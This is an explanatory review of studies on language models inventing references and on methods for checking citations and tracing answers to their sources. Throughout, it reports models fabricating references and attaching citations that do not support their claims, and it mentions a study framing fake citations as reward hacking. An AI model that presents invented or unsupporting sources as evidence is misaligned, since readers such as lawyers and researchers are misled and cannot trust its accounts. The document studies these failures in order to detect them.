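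Some invented titles pass because the model gives the same false authors every time. GPT-4 made up *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and, in all three sessions, attributed it to Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote a real textbook called *Introduction to Operations Research*. A false reference that is common in the training text could pass in the same way. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found the same wrong title in 16 published papers, and a model could learn such an error as well as it learns a real title.

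Agrawal and colleagues called their methods "only partially reliable and impractically expensive", and noted that looking titles up in a publication index would be more accurate. Their result matters mainly because it implies that a model often hallucinates a reference despite having information that could reveal it as invented.

### What later models changed

In an early improvement, models began to flag references they had invented. *ChatGPT as Research Scientist* (2024) reports that 39.1% of GPT-3.5's references and 23.1% of GPT-4's were fictional. GPT-3.5 flagged only 12.2% of its fictional references as fictional, while GPT-4 flagged 84.3%. The share of all references that were fictional and not flagged therefore fell from about 34% with GPT-3.5 to under 4% with GPT-4.

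A model can give such a warning only if the prompt allows it. Xu and colleagues required 13 models, released between December 2024 and September 2025, to supply exactly 10, 20 or 30 references at a time on 40 areas of computer science, without explanations or apologies. With search off, the share of references that the researchers' program could not trace ranged from 14.7% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 95.3% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. It was 21.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 42.5% for GPT-5. Because the models could not decline, these figures provide little evidence of how often a model would invent a reference in an ordinary conversation.

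Xu and colleagues also showed each model 100 references from published papers, half of them valid, and asked whether each was accurate. Even with search on, the models were right only 38% of the time on average, while guessing would give 50%. The best model, Baidu's ERNIE, scored 56% by rejecting nearly everything, including 44 of the 50 valid references. Unlike in the 2023 task, the models had not generated these references themselves. The prompt also asked whether the title, authors, year and venue were all accurate, while the researchers' program compared only titles. This may explain part of the low score, but the result is still a reason not to rely on a model's yes or no about a reference.

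### How many "invented" references are real works with errors

Another large comparison of models shows that the error rate depends heavily on what counts as an invented reference. For *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) collected 69,557 references from ten mostly small, inexpensive models on 101 topics in engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. A program searched for each reference in three scholarly databases and scored the best match out of 100, with up to 60 points for the title and 20 each for the authors and year. Naser counted every reference that scored below 80 as hallucinated. By this measure, the rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

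However, 58% of these "hallucinated" references scored between 65 and 79. When Naser had another model search the web for 75 references in that range, it confirmed that 71 were real. Counting every reference in that range as real lowers the overall hallucination rate from 42% to 17%, and Haiku 4.5's from 56.8% to 22.8%. Most of the "hallucinated" references were therefore probably real works that the model had described imperfectly.

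However, the audit's headline rates may understate the errors that models make when working from memory alone, because they probably include a part of the study in which the models chose papers from a supplied list. When Naser asked for recent advances, 74.1% of the models' references did not match the databases. When he asked for the most influential papers, 55.0% did not match. Both rates are higher than the overall 42%, so the total must include other responses with lower rates.

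Naser also found no references in 3,030 responses to prompts that told the models not to cite anything. Naser concludes that models invent references only when asked for them, but this test cannot show what a model does when a prompt neither requests nor forbids references.

Newer models were not always better. The rate fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Counting near matches as real shrinks both changes but does not eliminate them.

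Models often get reference details wrong even when they can look them up. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and lead authors of 931 real papers and asked for a BibTeX entry for each. BibTeX is a format that lists the details of a reference field by field. All three models had web search, so the experiment did not test memory alone. The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were correct in every field. Even the 50.9% figure is generous, because the author field counted as correct if the first author's surname matched.

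Memory still seems to have played a large part. The models got 92.7% of fields right for widely cited papers but 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026, although they searched for nearly all of the recent ones. The share of correct page numbers fell from 93.2% to 41.4%. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that a model often finds the right paper and then fills in the details from memory instead of copying them. They could not confirm this because the search tools do not show where each detail came from.

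A wrong detail in a citation is weak evidence that the cited work is invented. Of the 1,372 entries with errors, 895 had only one or two wrong or missing fields, and just 14 had three or more fields that clearly belonged to a different paper. Many errors were also easy to fix. When the researchers retrieved each paper's record from a bibliographic database and had the model revise its entry to match, the share of fully correct entries rose to 78.3%.

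### References that recur

Agrawal and colleagues looked for agreement about a reference's authors. A simpler check is whether the reference itself comes up again when someone repeats the request or puts it to another model. Naser measured how often such references matched a database record:

| Where the reference appeared | Share matched |
|---|---|
| In one of three runs of the same model | 28.6% |
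| In two or three runs of the same model | 88.9% |
| In the output of one model only | 16.5% |
| In the output of two models | 87.4% |
| In the output of three or more models | 95.6% |

Real titles probably repeat more often across runs than invented ones because a well-known work has only one title, while a model can invent many plausible ones. Xu and colleagues also found this pattern, using a score that is 0 if every title in a set of repeated runs is different and approaches 1 as titles repeat. GPT-5 scored 0.51 for valid references and 0.04 for invalid ones.

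Naser's figures may overstate how well the method works. If they include references that models chose from the same supplied list, some of the agreement comes from the list and not from memory. Discarding every reference that a model gave in only one run would remove real works, since more than a quarter of those references were verified. These are likely to be the obscure works that a researcher would have most trouble finding without help. The method would also accept a false reference that several models had learned from the same published error.

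Naser's other detector is a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups. It uses only the text of the reference, from which it takes 27 features such as title length and number of authors. Invented references tended to name fewer authors, and only 5% included "et al.", compared with 22% of verified ones. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.876 on references from models included in its training data. On references from other models, the average was 0.834, ranging from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini. It is therefore useful for deciding which references to look up first, but a developer could easily remove such clues by training a model to write longer lists of authors.

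### From a bad reference to a bad answer

An answer with an invented reference can still be correct, because a model can learn a fact without learning where it appeared. The fact may appear many times in the training text, in different words, while the details of any one source for it appear much less often.

Testing this inference requires marking both the answers and the references, which the studies above did not do. Zuccon, Koopman and Shaik (2023) marked both in *ChatGPT Hallucinates when Attributing Answers*. They put 160 questions from crop growers and agricultural scientists to the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT and asked it for evidence. An agricultural scientist judged 13.1% of the answers correct, 37.5% partly correct and 49.4% wrong. Of the 450 references, 385 (86%) did not exist. Because so few of the references were real, many of the answers that were at least partly correct probably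 came with invented ones.

Zuccon and colleagues did not compare the accuracy of answers that had real references with that of answers that had invented ones, which would have tested the inference directly. They did examine 50 references that they could find online, and compared how well each supported ChatGPT's claims with whether the answer was correct:

| Support from the reference | Answer correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
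|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Partial | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| None | 7 | 18 | 14 |

There are too few cases to show whether support from the reference made a correct answer more likely, but the two did not always go together. In 25 of the 39 cases where the reference gave no support, the answer was at least partly correct. In another case, ChatGPT cited a real journal article with excellent evidence on how phosphorus affects soil carbon, but its answer did not use that evidence and was wrong.

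An invented reference should lower trust in an answer only to the extent that such references accompany wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose that 90% of wrong answers and 80% of right answers include one. Finding an invented reference then multiplies the odds of error by 0.9/0.8, which raises a 50% chance that the answer is wrong to only 53%. The calculation is different when the person asked for the reference itself, as in *Mata v. Avianca*. A lawyer who asks for a court decision and gets an invented one has a wrong answer, even if the legal principle attributed to it is sound.

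## Experiments that check answers against documents

When a model answers from memory, the reader can check the answer only by looking up the reference it gives. If documents are available, a program can compare each claim in the answer with those documents.

Suppose someone asks an assistant when the US broke away from England, and it replies, "Good question! The US declared independence on July 2, 1776, and Britain accepted it in the Treaty of Paris on September 3, 1783." A typical check has five steps.

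1. Split the reply into claims that make sense alone. Here they are the date of the declaration, Britain's acceptance of US independence in the treaty, and the date of the treaty. The program also has to replace "it" with "US independence".
2. Decide which parts need a source. "Good question!" does not.
3. Retrieve passages for each claim, or take the ones that the reply cites.
4. Run an entailment check on each claim. A dated summary of the treaty would support both claims about it. The date of the declaration is harder, because Congress voted for independence on July 2 and adopted the Declaration two days later. A passage with both dates supports the claim only if voting counts as declaring.
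5. Combine the results. If the check rejects July 2, two of the three claims have support, or 67%. Under a stricter rule, which rejects a sentence if any part of it lacks support, the whole sentence fails.

The same reply can therefore score 67% or zero, depending on how the tester combines the results.

### Citation recall and citation precision

The most common scores for cited answers come from ALCE, a benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. It contains 3,000 questions and a large collection of 100-word passages. ALCE usually treats each sentence of an answer as one statement, and *citation recall* is the share of statements that their cited passages, taken together, fully support, with uncited statements scoring zero.

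*Citation precision* is the share of citations that are useful. A citation scores zero if its statement lacks full support or if the citation is irrelevant. Let φ(P, s) be 1 if the entailment check finds that passage P implies statement s, and 0 if not. A cited passage c is irrelevant when

φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(the other cited passages, s) = 1

In other words, c does not support the statement alone, and the other passages support it without c.

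Suppose an answer gives the date of a declaration and cites passages 1 and 2, then gives the date of a treaty and cites passage 3. Passage 1 confirms the declaration's date, passage 2 is about colonial taxes, and passage 3 describes the treaty without dating it. One of the two statements is fully supported, so citation recall is 50%. Only one of the three citations, passage 1, counts as useful, so citation precision is 33%. If passage 2 also confirmed the declaration's date, it would count too, because ALCE does not penalize redundant evidence.

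With five passages in its prompt, ChatGPT had a citation recall of 73.6% on ambiguous factual questions and 51.1% on "how" and "why" questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5). When people judged a sample of the citations, ALCE's entailment check matched their judgments 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision. Precision is harder to check automatically, partly because the entailment check has no category for partial support.

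High scores on these measures don't guarantee a good answer. Gao and colleagues found that a program could get nearly perfect citation scores by copying the top search result and citing it, which is why ALCE also measures correctness and fluency. The scores also become less reliable when a developer uses them to select answers. Choosing the best of four ChatGPT answers by citation recall raised the automatic score on the factual questions by 8.6 points, but the score from human raters by only 4.6. Some answers were probably selected because the check wrongly accepted them.

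### Declining to answer when support is weak

GopherCite, a DeepMind system from March 2022 that backs its answers with quotations, was an early demonstration that a system can decline to answer when its evidence looks weak. It sends the question to Google Search, generates up to 64 answers with quotations, and scores them with a second model, called the reward model. It returns the highest-scoring answer, or replies "I don't know" if that score is below a threshold. Menick and colleagues trained the reward model on 33,242 pairs of answers that people had compared, and on their ratings of whether each answer was plausible and supported. The table gives the share of attempted answers that raters judged both plausible and supported.

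| Questions | Answering all | Answering about 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 80% | over 90% |
| ELI5 questions | 67% | over 80% |

These figures come from only 115 factual and 121 ELI5 questions. The reward model also learned people's general preferences, so its score did not measure support alone. Still, the score was a better guide to when to abstain than the probability the answering model assigned to its own answer.

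Abstention does not help when a quotation supports a false statement, as with the Red Bull answer. Menick and colleagues also warn about selective quotation. A quoted study may convince a reader who doesn't know that several later studies failed to replicate it.

GopherCite needed special training and a rule that forced its quotations to match the source. Most current models can produce matching quotations from a prompt alone. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (*Verifiable by Construction*, 2026) asked 14 models to answer 222 questions from four clinical guidelines and support every claim with a quotation. Eleven models attached a matching quotation to more than 90% of their claims.

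Claude Opus 5 had a matching quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but a model acting as judge found that the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. GPT-5-mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%. Opus 5's quotations nearly always supported part of the claim, and a second search of the same guideline sections for better quotations raised its rate of full support to 85.1%. About three quarters of its failures were therefore due to the choice of quotation, not a lack of evidence. A system that withheld every claim without a sufficient quotation would lose many that the guidelines support.

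Newer methods also set the threshold for abstaining more carefully. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) sets it using claims whose evidence is already known. Suppose a tester has 99 such claims and records, for each one, the highest score that an entailment check gives any of its supporting passages. The tester then uses the 90th highest of these scores as the threshold. If the search retrieves supporting passages for a new claim of the same kind, there is at least a 90% chance that one or more of them will reach the threshold.

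A second threshold, set in the same way, applies to passages that contradict the claim, so the method can distinguish claims that the documents refute from claims that they don't address. One test claim was that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed by 10 February 2020. One version of a Wikipedia paragraph gave 40,625 cases, which the method returned as support, and another gave 40,627, which it returned as refutation. When the method finds evidence on both sides, it chooses the side with the higher score. It abstains if the scores are equal or if no passage reaches either threshold.

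The guarantee covers only whether the right passage is among those returned, not whether the final verdict is correct. It also depends on new claims resembling the ones used to set the threshold. On a different set of claims, the method fell short of its target by up to 12.7 percentage points.

### How far checkers agree

Two checkers can produce very different error rates for the same claims and evidence. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) audited Reddit Answers, a search feature that writes answers from Reddit discussions. The study tested 2,000 claims against three sets of comments: those the answer quoted, those it listed as sources but didn't quote, and the eight most similar comments from the rest of the retrieved discussions. The checkers were MiniCheck, a model built for this task, and GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model. A claim counted as unsupported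 if the checker found no support in any of the three sets.

| | Judge: supported | Judge: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck: supported | 68.9% | 2.3% | 71.2% |
| MiniCheck: unsupported | 20.1% | 8.7% | 28.8% |
| Total | 89.0% | 11.0% | 100% |

The judge accepted about 70% of the claims that MiniCheck rejected. MiniCheck's accuracy on a standard benchmark, averaged over supported and unsupported claims, is 77.4%. If it were that accurate on both types of claim here, it would flag 28.8% of claims when only about 11% were unsupported, and roughly 20% of all claims would be supported but flagged by mistake. The table shows a similar pattern, so the judge's rate may be closer to the true rate. But MiniCheck's accuracy may be different on Reddit comments, and Goyal and colleagues treat neither rate as exact. The true rate could even be below 8.7%, because both checkers can wrongly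 reject the same supported claim. Both found the most unsupported claims in answers about finance, which suggests that comparisons between subjects are more reliable than the rates themselves.

Human experts can't always settle such disagreements. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, March 2026) reports an experiment in which PhD-level specialists checked AI-generated research reports in their own fields. The researchers had hidden 143 claims with known labels in the reports, and 120 of these contained planted errors, such as a reversed cause and effect. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, although rejecting all of them would have scored 84%. They evidently accepted many of the planted errors.

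The specialists did much better when they reviewed AI agents' verdicts and reasons. Their accuracy rose to 80.4% after one round and to 90.9% after three, with a stronger agent each round. In the first round, they fixed their answers on 22.4% of the hidden claims because of a correct agent and were misled by a wrong one on 2.8%.

Huang and colleagues then used the revised labels to test automatic checkers on 621 claims. The table shows three of the checkers, with miss rates estimated from the published scores.

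| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims rejected | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, which reads search snippets | 55.9% | 59% | about 20% |
| GPT-Researcher, a research agent | 69.1% | 1% | about 75% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 8% | about 20% |

About 60% of the claims were supported, so a program that accepted every claim would have done at least as well as SAFE. The three other snippet-based checkers in the test scored between 52.5% and 58.5%. DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own system, reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions about the details. Its lead may be exaggerated, because two versions of it were among the agents whose arguments helped revise the labels. It also costs $1.16 per claim with the older model GPT-4.1, compared with $0.18 for GPT-Researcher.

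Newer models do not remove the problem. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight model judges on 624 pairs of claims and citations, many with deliberate errors. Nearly all the links worked and 79.3% of the sources were relevant, but only 18.4% supported the claim. The judges' F1 scores for assessing support ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of accepted citations that were good with the share of good citations that were accepted. The differences were too small to show that any judge was better than the others, so paying for a larger model may gain little.

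Checkers often agree that a claim has a problem but disagree about what the problem is. *GANDR* (2026) describes a legal tool that labels claims as supported, partly supported, unsupported or miscited. Two annotators with legal training labelled 148 of its claims, and the tool's labels matched theirs exactly for only 45.8% of them. The tool and the annotators often agreed that a claim lacked full support but chose different labels for it. The sample included the same number of claims for each label the tool assigned, so it had a larger share of difficult cases than ordinary use would. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) also found it difficult to judge support for legal claims, even when the checker already had the cited authority.

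### Why checkers raise false alarms

Many false alarms involve true claims that the available documents don't contain. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer ELI5 questions from memory, then attached the most similar retrieved passage to each sentence. These answers scored higher for correctness than answers written with the passages provided (18.6% against 12.0%), but much lower for citation recall (15.5% against 51.1%). The researchers read the answers and found that many were correct but did not resemble any retrieved passage.

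*GANDR* notes that claims about absence, such as "no US president was ever an AI researcher", cause the same problem. A check can also fail to distinguish a source that does not exist from one it cannot reach. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) gives this as one reason an automatic check of citations matched human labels on only 46% of a sample. The study therefore used a model with web search to review every citation the check had not confirmed.

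Checkers also raise false alarms when the evidence is spread across several passages. A checker that reads one passage at a time cannot confirm the total length of the *Lord of the Rings* films if each passage gives the running time of one film. Huang and colleagues attribute the high rejection rates of snippet-based checkers to this problem, since claims in research reports rarely match a single sentence in a source. ALCE partly avoids the problem by joining all the cited passages before the check, but this works only if the answer cites all the necessary evidence.

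Paraphrasing also makes answers harder to check. Reddit Answers rewrites and merges comments instead of copying them, which Goyal and colleagues suggest partly explains why their two checkers disagreed. If several users describe getting a refund after disputing a charge, an answer might state that "disputing often works". The checker then has to decide whether a few stories are enough to support "often".

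### Why checkers miss unsupported claims

The opposite error often involves a source that covers the right topic but does not establish the claim. Leung and colleagues give the example of a claim that a Taylor series, a way of approximating a mathematical function, is a *finite* sum of terms. The cited textbook discusses Taylor series but defines them as *infinite* sums. A checker that looks for shared subject matter would accept the citation. Huang and colleagues found that general research agents often made this mistake, which accounts for GPT-Researcher's high rate of misses.

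Claims that go slightly beyond their source are also easy to miss, and people write them too. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) reports a check of its own first draft in which every figure taken from another work had to be backed by an exact quotation. Five of the 15 claims failed. One contradicted its source, and four were broader than the evidence. The sample is tiny, but these errors occurred even though the author had read the papers and was not working to a deadline.

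A checker can also miss a claim because it never receives the claim. If the program that splits the answer into claims leaves out "on September 3, 1783", the date goes unchecked. *GANDR*'s test could not detect these omissions, because the annotators labelled only the claims that the tool had already extracted. An entailment check also cannot detect that a model answered from memory and then cited a passage that happened to agree.

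### Which sentences need a source

A missing citation is a warning sign only where a citation is needed. ALCE's scoring mostly leaves out this distinction because nearly every sentence in its answers contains information, but that isn't true of every model's answers. In the clinical test by Zhang and colleagues, 568 of GPT-5-mini's 574 sentences made a checkable claim, but only 345 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 792 did. Haiku cited a source for about 258 of those 345 claims, or 75%. If none of its other sentences had a citation, counting all 792 would lower the figure to 33%, and most of the sentences without a citation would not need one.

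Zhang and colleagues used a language model to find the sentences with claims. In *Think Before You Attribute*, Batista, Vatai and Wahib (2025) instead tried a classifier that needs much less computation. It predicts whether a sentence needs no reference, one reference or several, using 24 measurements of the text, including its length, readability and number of names. They trained and tested it on two existing collections of cited answers, WebGLM-QA and HAGRID, and on a version of HAGRID that they corrected by hand.

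| Collection | Classifier's accuracy | Accuracy of always predicting one reference |
|---|---|---|
| WebGLM-QA | 63.9% | 63% |
| HAGRID | 70.6% | 71% |
| HAGRID, corrected | 95.7% | 84% |

On the original collections, the classifier was about as accurate as a program that always predicts one reference. This was partly because the labels recorded how many references a sentence had, not how many it needed. For example, "Scotland's national dish is haggis" had three references, while "The atomic number of mercury is 80" had none.

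The result on the corrected collection is much better, but it may be too optimistic. As examples of faulty labels, Batista and colleagues give sentences where they agreed with the classifier rather than the original label. If they looked at its predictions while making corrections, the new labels would tend to agree with it. Only 403 of the 7,308 corrected examples needed no reference, so the classifier had few such sentences to learn from. When the researchers tried it on AI summaries of a scientific paper, it rarely marked a sentence as needing no reference.

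## Experiments that test which source produced an answer

Researchers have to examine how a model produced an answer to tell whether it came from a passage or from memory, because an entailment check cannot show this. Many of their methods assume that invented content depends only weakly on the documents in the prompt. Gumaan lists such checks among the main ways to detect hallucinations.

How strongly a statement depends on the documents does not always show whether it is true. A model can misread a passage and make a false statement that depends strongly on it, while a correct answer from memory may depend on the documents as little as an invented one does. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) therefore treat influence and support separately. They first look for the passages that led to a statement, then check whether those passages support it.

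### Attention, removal and contrast

The measure of influence that takes the least compute uses *attention*, the part of a language model that sets how much each token draws on each earlier one. Adding up the attention weights between an answer and a passage, across the model's hundreds of attention heads, roughly measures how much the answer draws on the passage. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that average attention identified influential sentences nearly as well as their own method for Llama-3-8B, but much less well for Phi-3-mini.

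A more direct method is to remove a passage and see how far the probability of the original answer falls. But removing one passage at a time can be misleading. Suppose two passages both date an album to 1968, and the model gives "1968" a probability of 0.9 if it has at least one of them and 0.1 if it has neither. Removing either passage alone leaves the probability at 0.9, so neither seems to matter.

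ContextCite avoids this by removing many random combinations of sentences. It converts each resulting probability p to log-odds,

log(p / (1 − p))

and fits a formula that adds up a weight for each sentence still present. In the album example, the log-odds are 2.2 with either passage and −2.2 with neither. When the first passage is present, the log-odds are always 2.2. When it is absent, they are 2.2 half the time and −2.2 the other half, for an average of 0. The first passage therefore gets a weight of about 2.2, and so does the second. The fitting method also pushes small weights to zero, since most statements depend on only a few sentences. For one answer about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random combinations were enough to find the two sentences mainly responsible among 98.

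Cohen-Wang and colleagues then gave Llama-3-8B the most influential sentences and asked whether one of its own answers was correct. Its judgments were more accurate than when it had the whole context. ContextCite also identified hidden malicious instructions as the most influential text in over 95% of cases. Its main drawback is that it has to run the model 32 to 256 times per statement. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) reduces this computation by using removal experiments to learn which attention heads matter, so that new answers need no further removals.

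The remaining approach compares the model's probabilities with and without the documents. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, call their version MIRAGE. For each token of the answer, it calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

sum over possible tokens of p × log(p / q)

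Here p is a token's probability with the documents and q is its probability without them. If the model is choosing between two years and the documents raise the probability of "1968" from 10% to 98%, the divergence is about 2.16. If they raise the probability of "Berlin" from 95% to 98%, with "Bonn" as the only alternative, the divergence is only 0.012. MIRAGE selects the tokens with high divergence, then finds the document responsible for the change using the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive its output is to each part of the input.

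On 1,144 answers in five languages, MIRAGE agreed with human judgements 86.7% of the time, compared with 84.2% for an entailment check run on English translations. The human judges assessed whether each document supported the answer, because the text doesn't show which document the model used. The result therefore shows that the documents that influence an answer are usually the ones that support it, but it doesn't show that MIRAGE finds the true source.

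Tracing sources is harder in long conversations. In an example from *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026), an airline's AI agent tells a customer that travel insurance will cover a full refund. The claim comes from the customer's health problem and an entry in the booking record, which the agent had combined a few messages earlier. Tracing the claim in one step leads to a message confirming the cancellation, which does not mention insurance. When Tang and colleagues repeated the trace from each intermediate message, they found 82–94% of the original sources, up from 11–38%. They caution that finding a claim's source does not prove the claim true.

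### Detectors that use these measures

Researchers have combined such measures into hallucination detectors. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) trace each fragment of an answer back through the model's calculations. They found that invented fragments drew more on the model's own earlier text and less on the documents. Their detector had F1 scores of 76.6% and 81.8% on answers by two Llama models in RAGTruth, a collection in which people marked the hallucinations. Giving every answer the same label could score up to 68% on the first set. On Dolly-15k, another set of questions with documents, the detector scored 82.2% and 89.7%.

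These scores don't show how much the internal measurements contribute. The detector uses those measurements to choose which earlier fragments to compare with each part of the answer, but it makes the comparison with AlignScore, a model already trained to judge whether two texts agree.

Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, feed the finished answer and its source to a separate, smaller "reader" model and measure that model's attention and other internal activity. This method can check answers from commercial models whose internal calculations are not public. Across seven reader models, the best AUROCs on RAGTruth ranged from 0.814 to 0.837. They were above 0.99 on HaluEval, where the errors are mostly swapped names and facts, but only 0.733 to 0.768 on LLM-AggreFact, which the researchers had kept out of training. A version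 of the entailment checker MiniCheck was 5 to 8 percentage points more accurate on LLM-AggreFact. Singh and colleagues attribute this to shortening the source documents during training.

Because the smaller model did not write the answer, its attention cannot show where the answer came from. The detector measures how well the answer fits the source, so it is closer to an entailment check than to a test of provenance.

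### Citations chosen after the answer

Wallat and colleagues tested whether models choose citations by matching words. They asked Command-R+, a model trained to answer with citations, questions that people had typed into Google, and gave it five Wikipedia passages for each. They then took a short phrase that the model had cited a source for, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another document and asked again. When the model repeated the phrase, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was chosen at random, 57% if the model had identified it as relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

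The phrase alone was not evidence for the answer, so these citations suggest the model was matching words. But the passages that originally supported the answer were still in the prompt, so the model may have taken the answer from them. The test therefore finds badly chosen citations but doesn't measure how often a model answers from memory. The planted phrases were designed to mislead the model, so 57% is not an estimate for ordinary use.

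*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) provides some evidence of how this matching works inside a model. van Dort and Heuss asked Llama-3.1-8B simple questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. For the capital of Uganda, the relevant document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." They copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other and checked whether it began a citation. Copying the state at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to switch the citation on or off, although the question was identical in both runs. The state at the answer mattered less. They conclude that the model can produce the citation through a separate process that relies heavily on matching names. The experiment used one small model and one-sentence documents, where a matching name is a good clue that the document is relevant. Longer documents that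 mention the same name for different reasons would be a harder test.

### Changing a fact in the passages

Abbas and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of where an answer came from. They asked each of six models 800 factual questions, with five passages per question, then changed numbers in the passages and asked again. The changed numbers, usually years, appeared in both the answer and the passages but not in the question.

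One question was who plays Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*. The altered passages dated the film to 1952, but Qwen2.5-7B still dated it to 1977 and cited three of those passages, so the claim counted as coming from memory. When altered passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, the model also gave 1967, so that claim counted as coming from the passages.

| Model | Claims classified | From memory | Share from memory | Share of memory claims with a citation |
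|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 498 | 6 | 1.2% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 417 | 27 | 6.5% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 456 | 38 | 8.3% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 426 | 35 | 8.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 420 | 56 | 13.3% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 446 | 70 | 15.7% | 94% |

The four larger models cited sources for 89% to 100% of claims from memory and 93% to 98% of claims from the passages, so the presence of a citation barely helps tell the two apart. The smallest models cited less in both cases because they often ignored the required format.

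The rates depend on how far the experimenters move the date. For Qwen2.5-7B, 4.6% of claims came from memory when the false date was 2 to 5 years off, 8.2% when it was 18 to 40 years off (the setting used in the table), and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. It is reasonable for a model to reject an absurd date, and Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that they are partly measuring "resistance to contradicting evidence". The model may have used the passages when they gave the right date, and turned to memory only because the new date looked wrong. The smallest change is probably the best guide to ordinary use, but Abbas and colleagues tested it on only two models.

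The rate also depends on small details of the method. An earlier version left the passage titles unchanged, so a model could read "2016" in the title of a passage whose text gave a different year. Fixing this, and leaving out numbers that appeared in the question, lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. Showing the model more examples of cited answers raised the rate from 5.4% with none to 12.6% with four.

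Qwen2.5-14B often noticed the change. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the altered year, 2029, but warned that the dates seemed too high. In 140 cases, it reported the false value, gave the one it remembered and objected to the source. Abbas and colleagues count these as claims from the passages, and excluding them would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20%. Three volunteers also judged 120 of the model's answers. The majority disagreed with 20 of the automatic labels, and in 18 of these cases thought that a claim labelled as coming from the passages had come from memory.

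All the models were small and freely available, with at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). The rate rose with size among the Qwen models, but this doesn't show what much larger commercial models would do. The method also works only on answers that share a number with the passages, which was true of about 70% of answers to the main set of questions but only 16.5% of longer explanations. Even on the main set, about a fifth of cases were left unclassified because the answer contained neither value.

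### Why the entailment checks scored near chance

Abbas and colleagues then tried to identify which claims the models had made from memory without changing the passages and asking again. An entailment check did about as well as chance, with an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.55 for all six models, and three other checkers did little better. The researchers explain that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so the claim passes the check.

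That explanation does not fit their experiment well, because they had removed the asserted value from the passages. Among the claims by Qwen2.5-7B that carried a citation, none of the 35 from memory cited a passage containing the number in the claim, while 96.5% of the others did. Searching the cited passage for the number would have had an AUROC of about 0.98, though only because the experimenters had created this difference. The checker nevertheless gave the claims from memory a higher average entailment score, 0.329 compared with 0.214. It seems to handle numbers poorly, since it missed contradictions in the claims from memory and also gave low scores to many claims whose number was in the cited passage. Other detectors can do better. Those of Singh and colleagues found nearly all the swapped facts in HaluEval, although they had been trained on similar examples.

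The broader point still holds for ordinary use. If nobody had altered the passages, even a perfect entailment check would accept both kinds of claim, because a passage can support a claim that didn't come from it. The near-chance scores add little evidence for this point. A better test would give the checker the original answers with the original passages.

### Knowing a fact and using a passage

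The other methods Abbas and colleagues compared did better when they focused on the disputed number. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the six models, with claims from memory as positives.

| What the method measures | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Change in the model's probabilities at the disputed number, with and without the passages | 0.79 |
| The same kind of change over the whole sentence | 0.67–0.70 |
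| Influence of individual passages | 0.59–0.67 |
| Entailment | 0.51 |

Measuring a whole sentence dilutes the result because perhaps one token in a dozen carries the disputed number. ContextCite, which the researchers ran only on Qwen2.5-7B, had an AUROC of 0.507. With just 35 claims from memory, the 95% interval runs from 0.41 to 0.61, so it might be slightly better than guessing but is unlikely to be good at this task. This doesn't contradict its earlier success, because it was built to predict what happens when passages are removed. Removing them may change little if the model already knows the answer, even if it was following the passages.

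The best method has the same problem. If a model already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany, giving it documents hardly changes the probability of "Berlin", whether or not it takes the answer from them. A small change therefore suggests that the model knew the answer, which makes it more likely, but not certain, that the model answered from memory.

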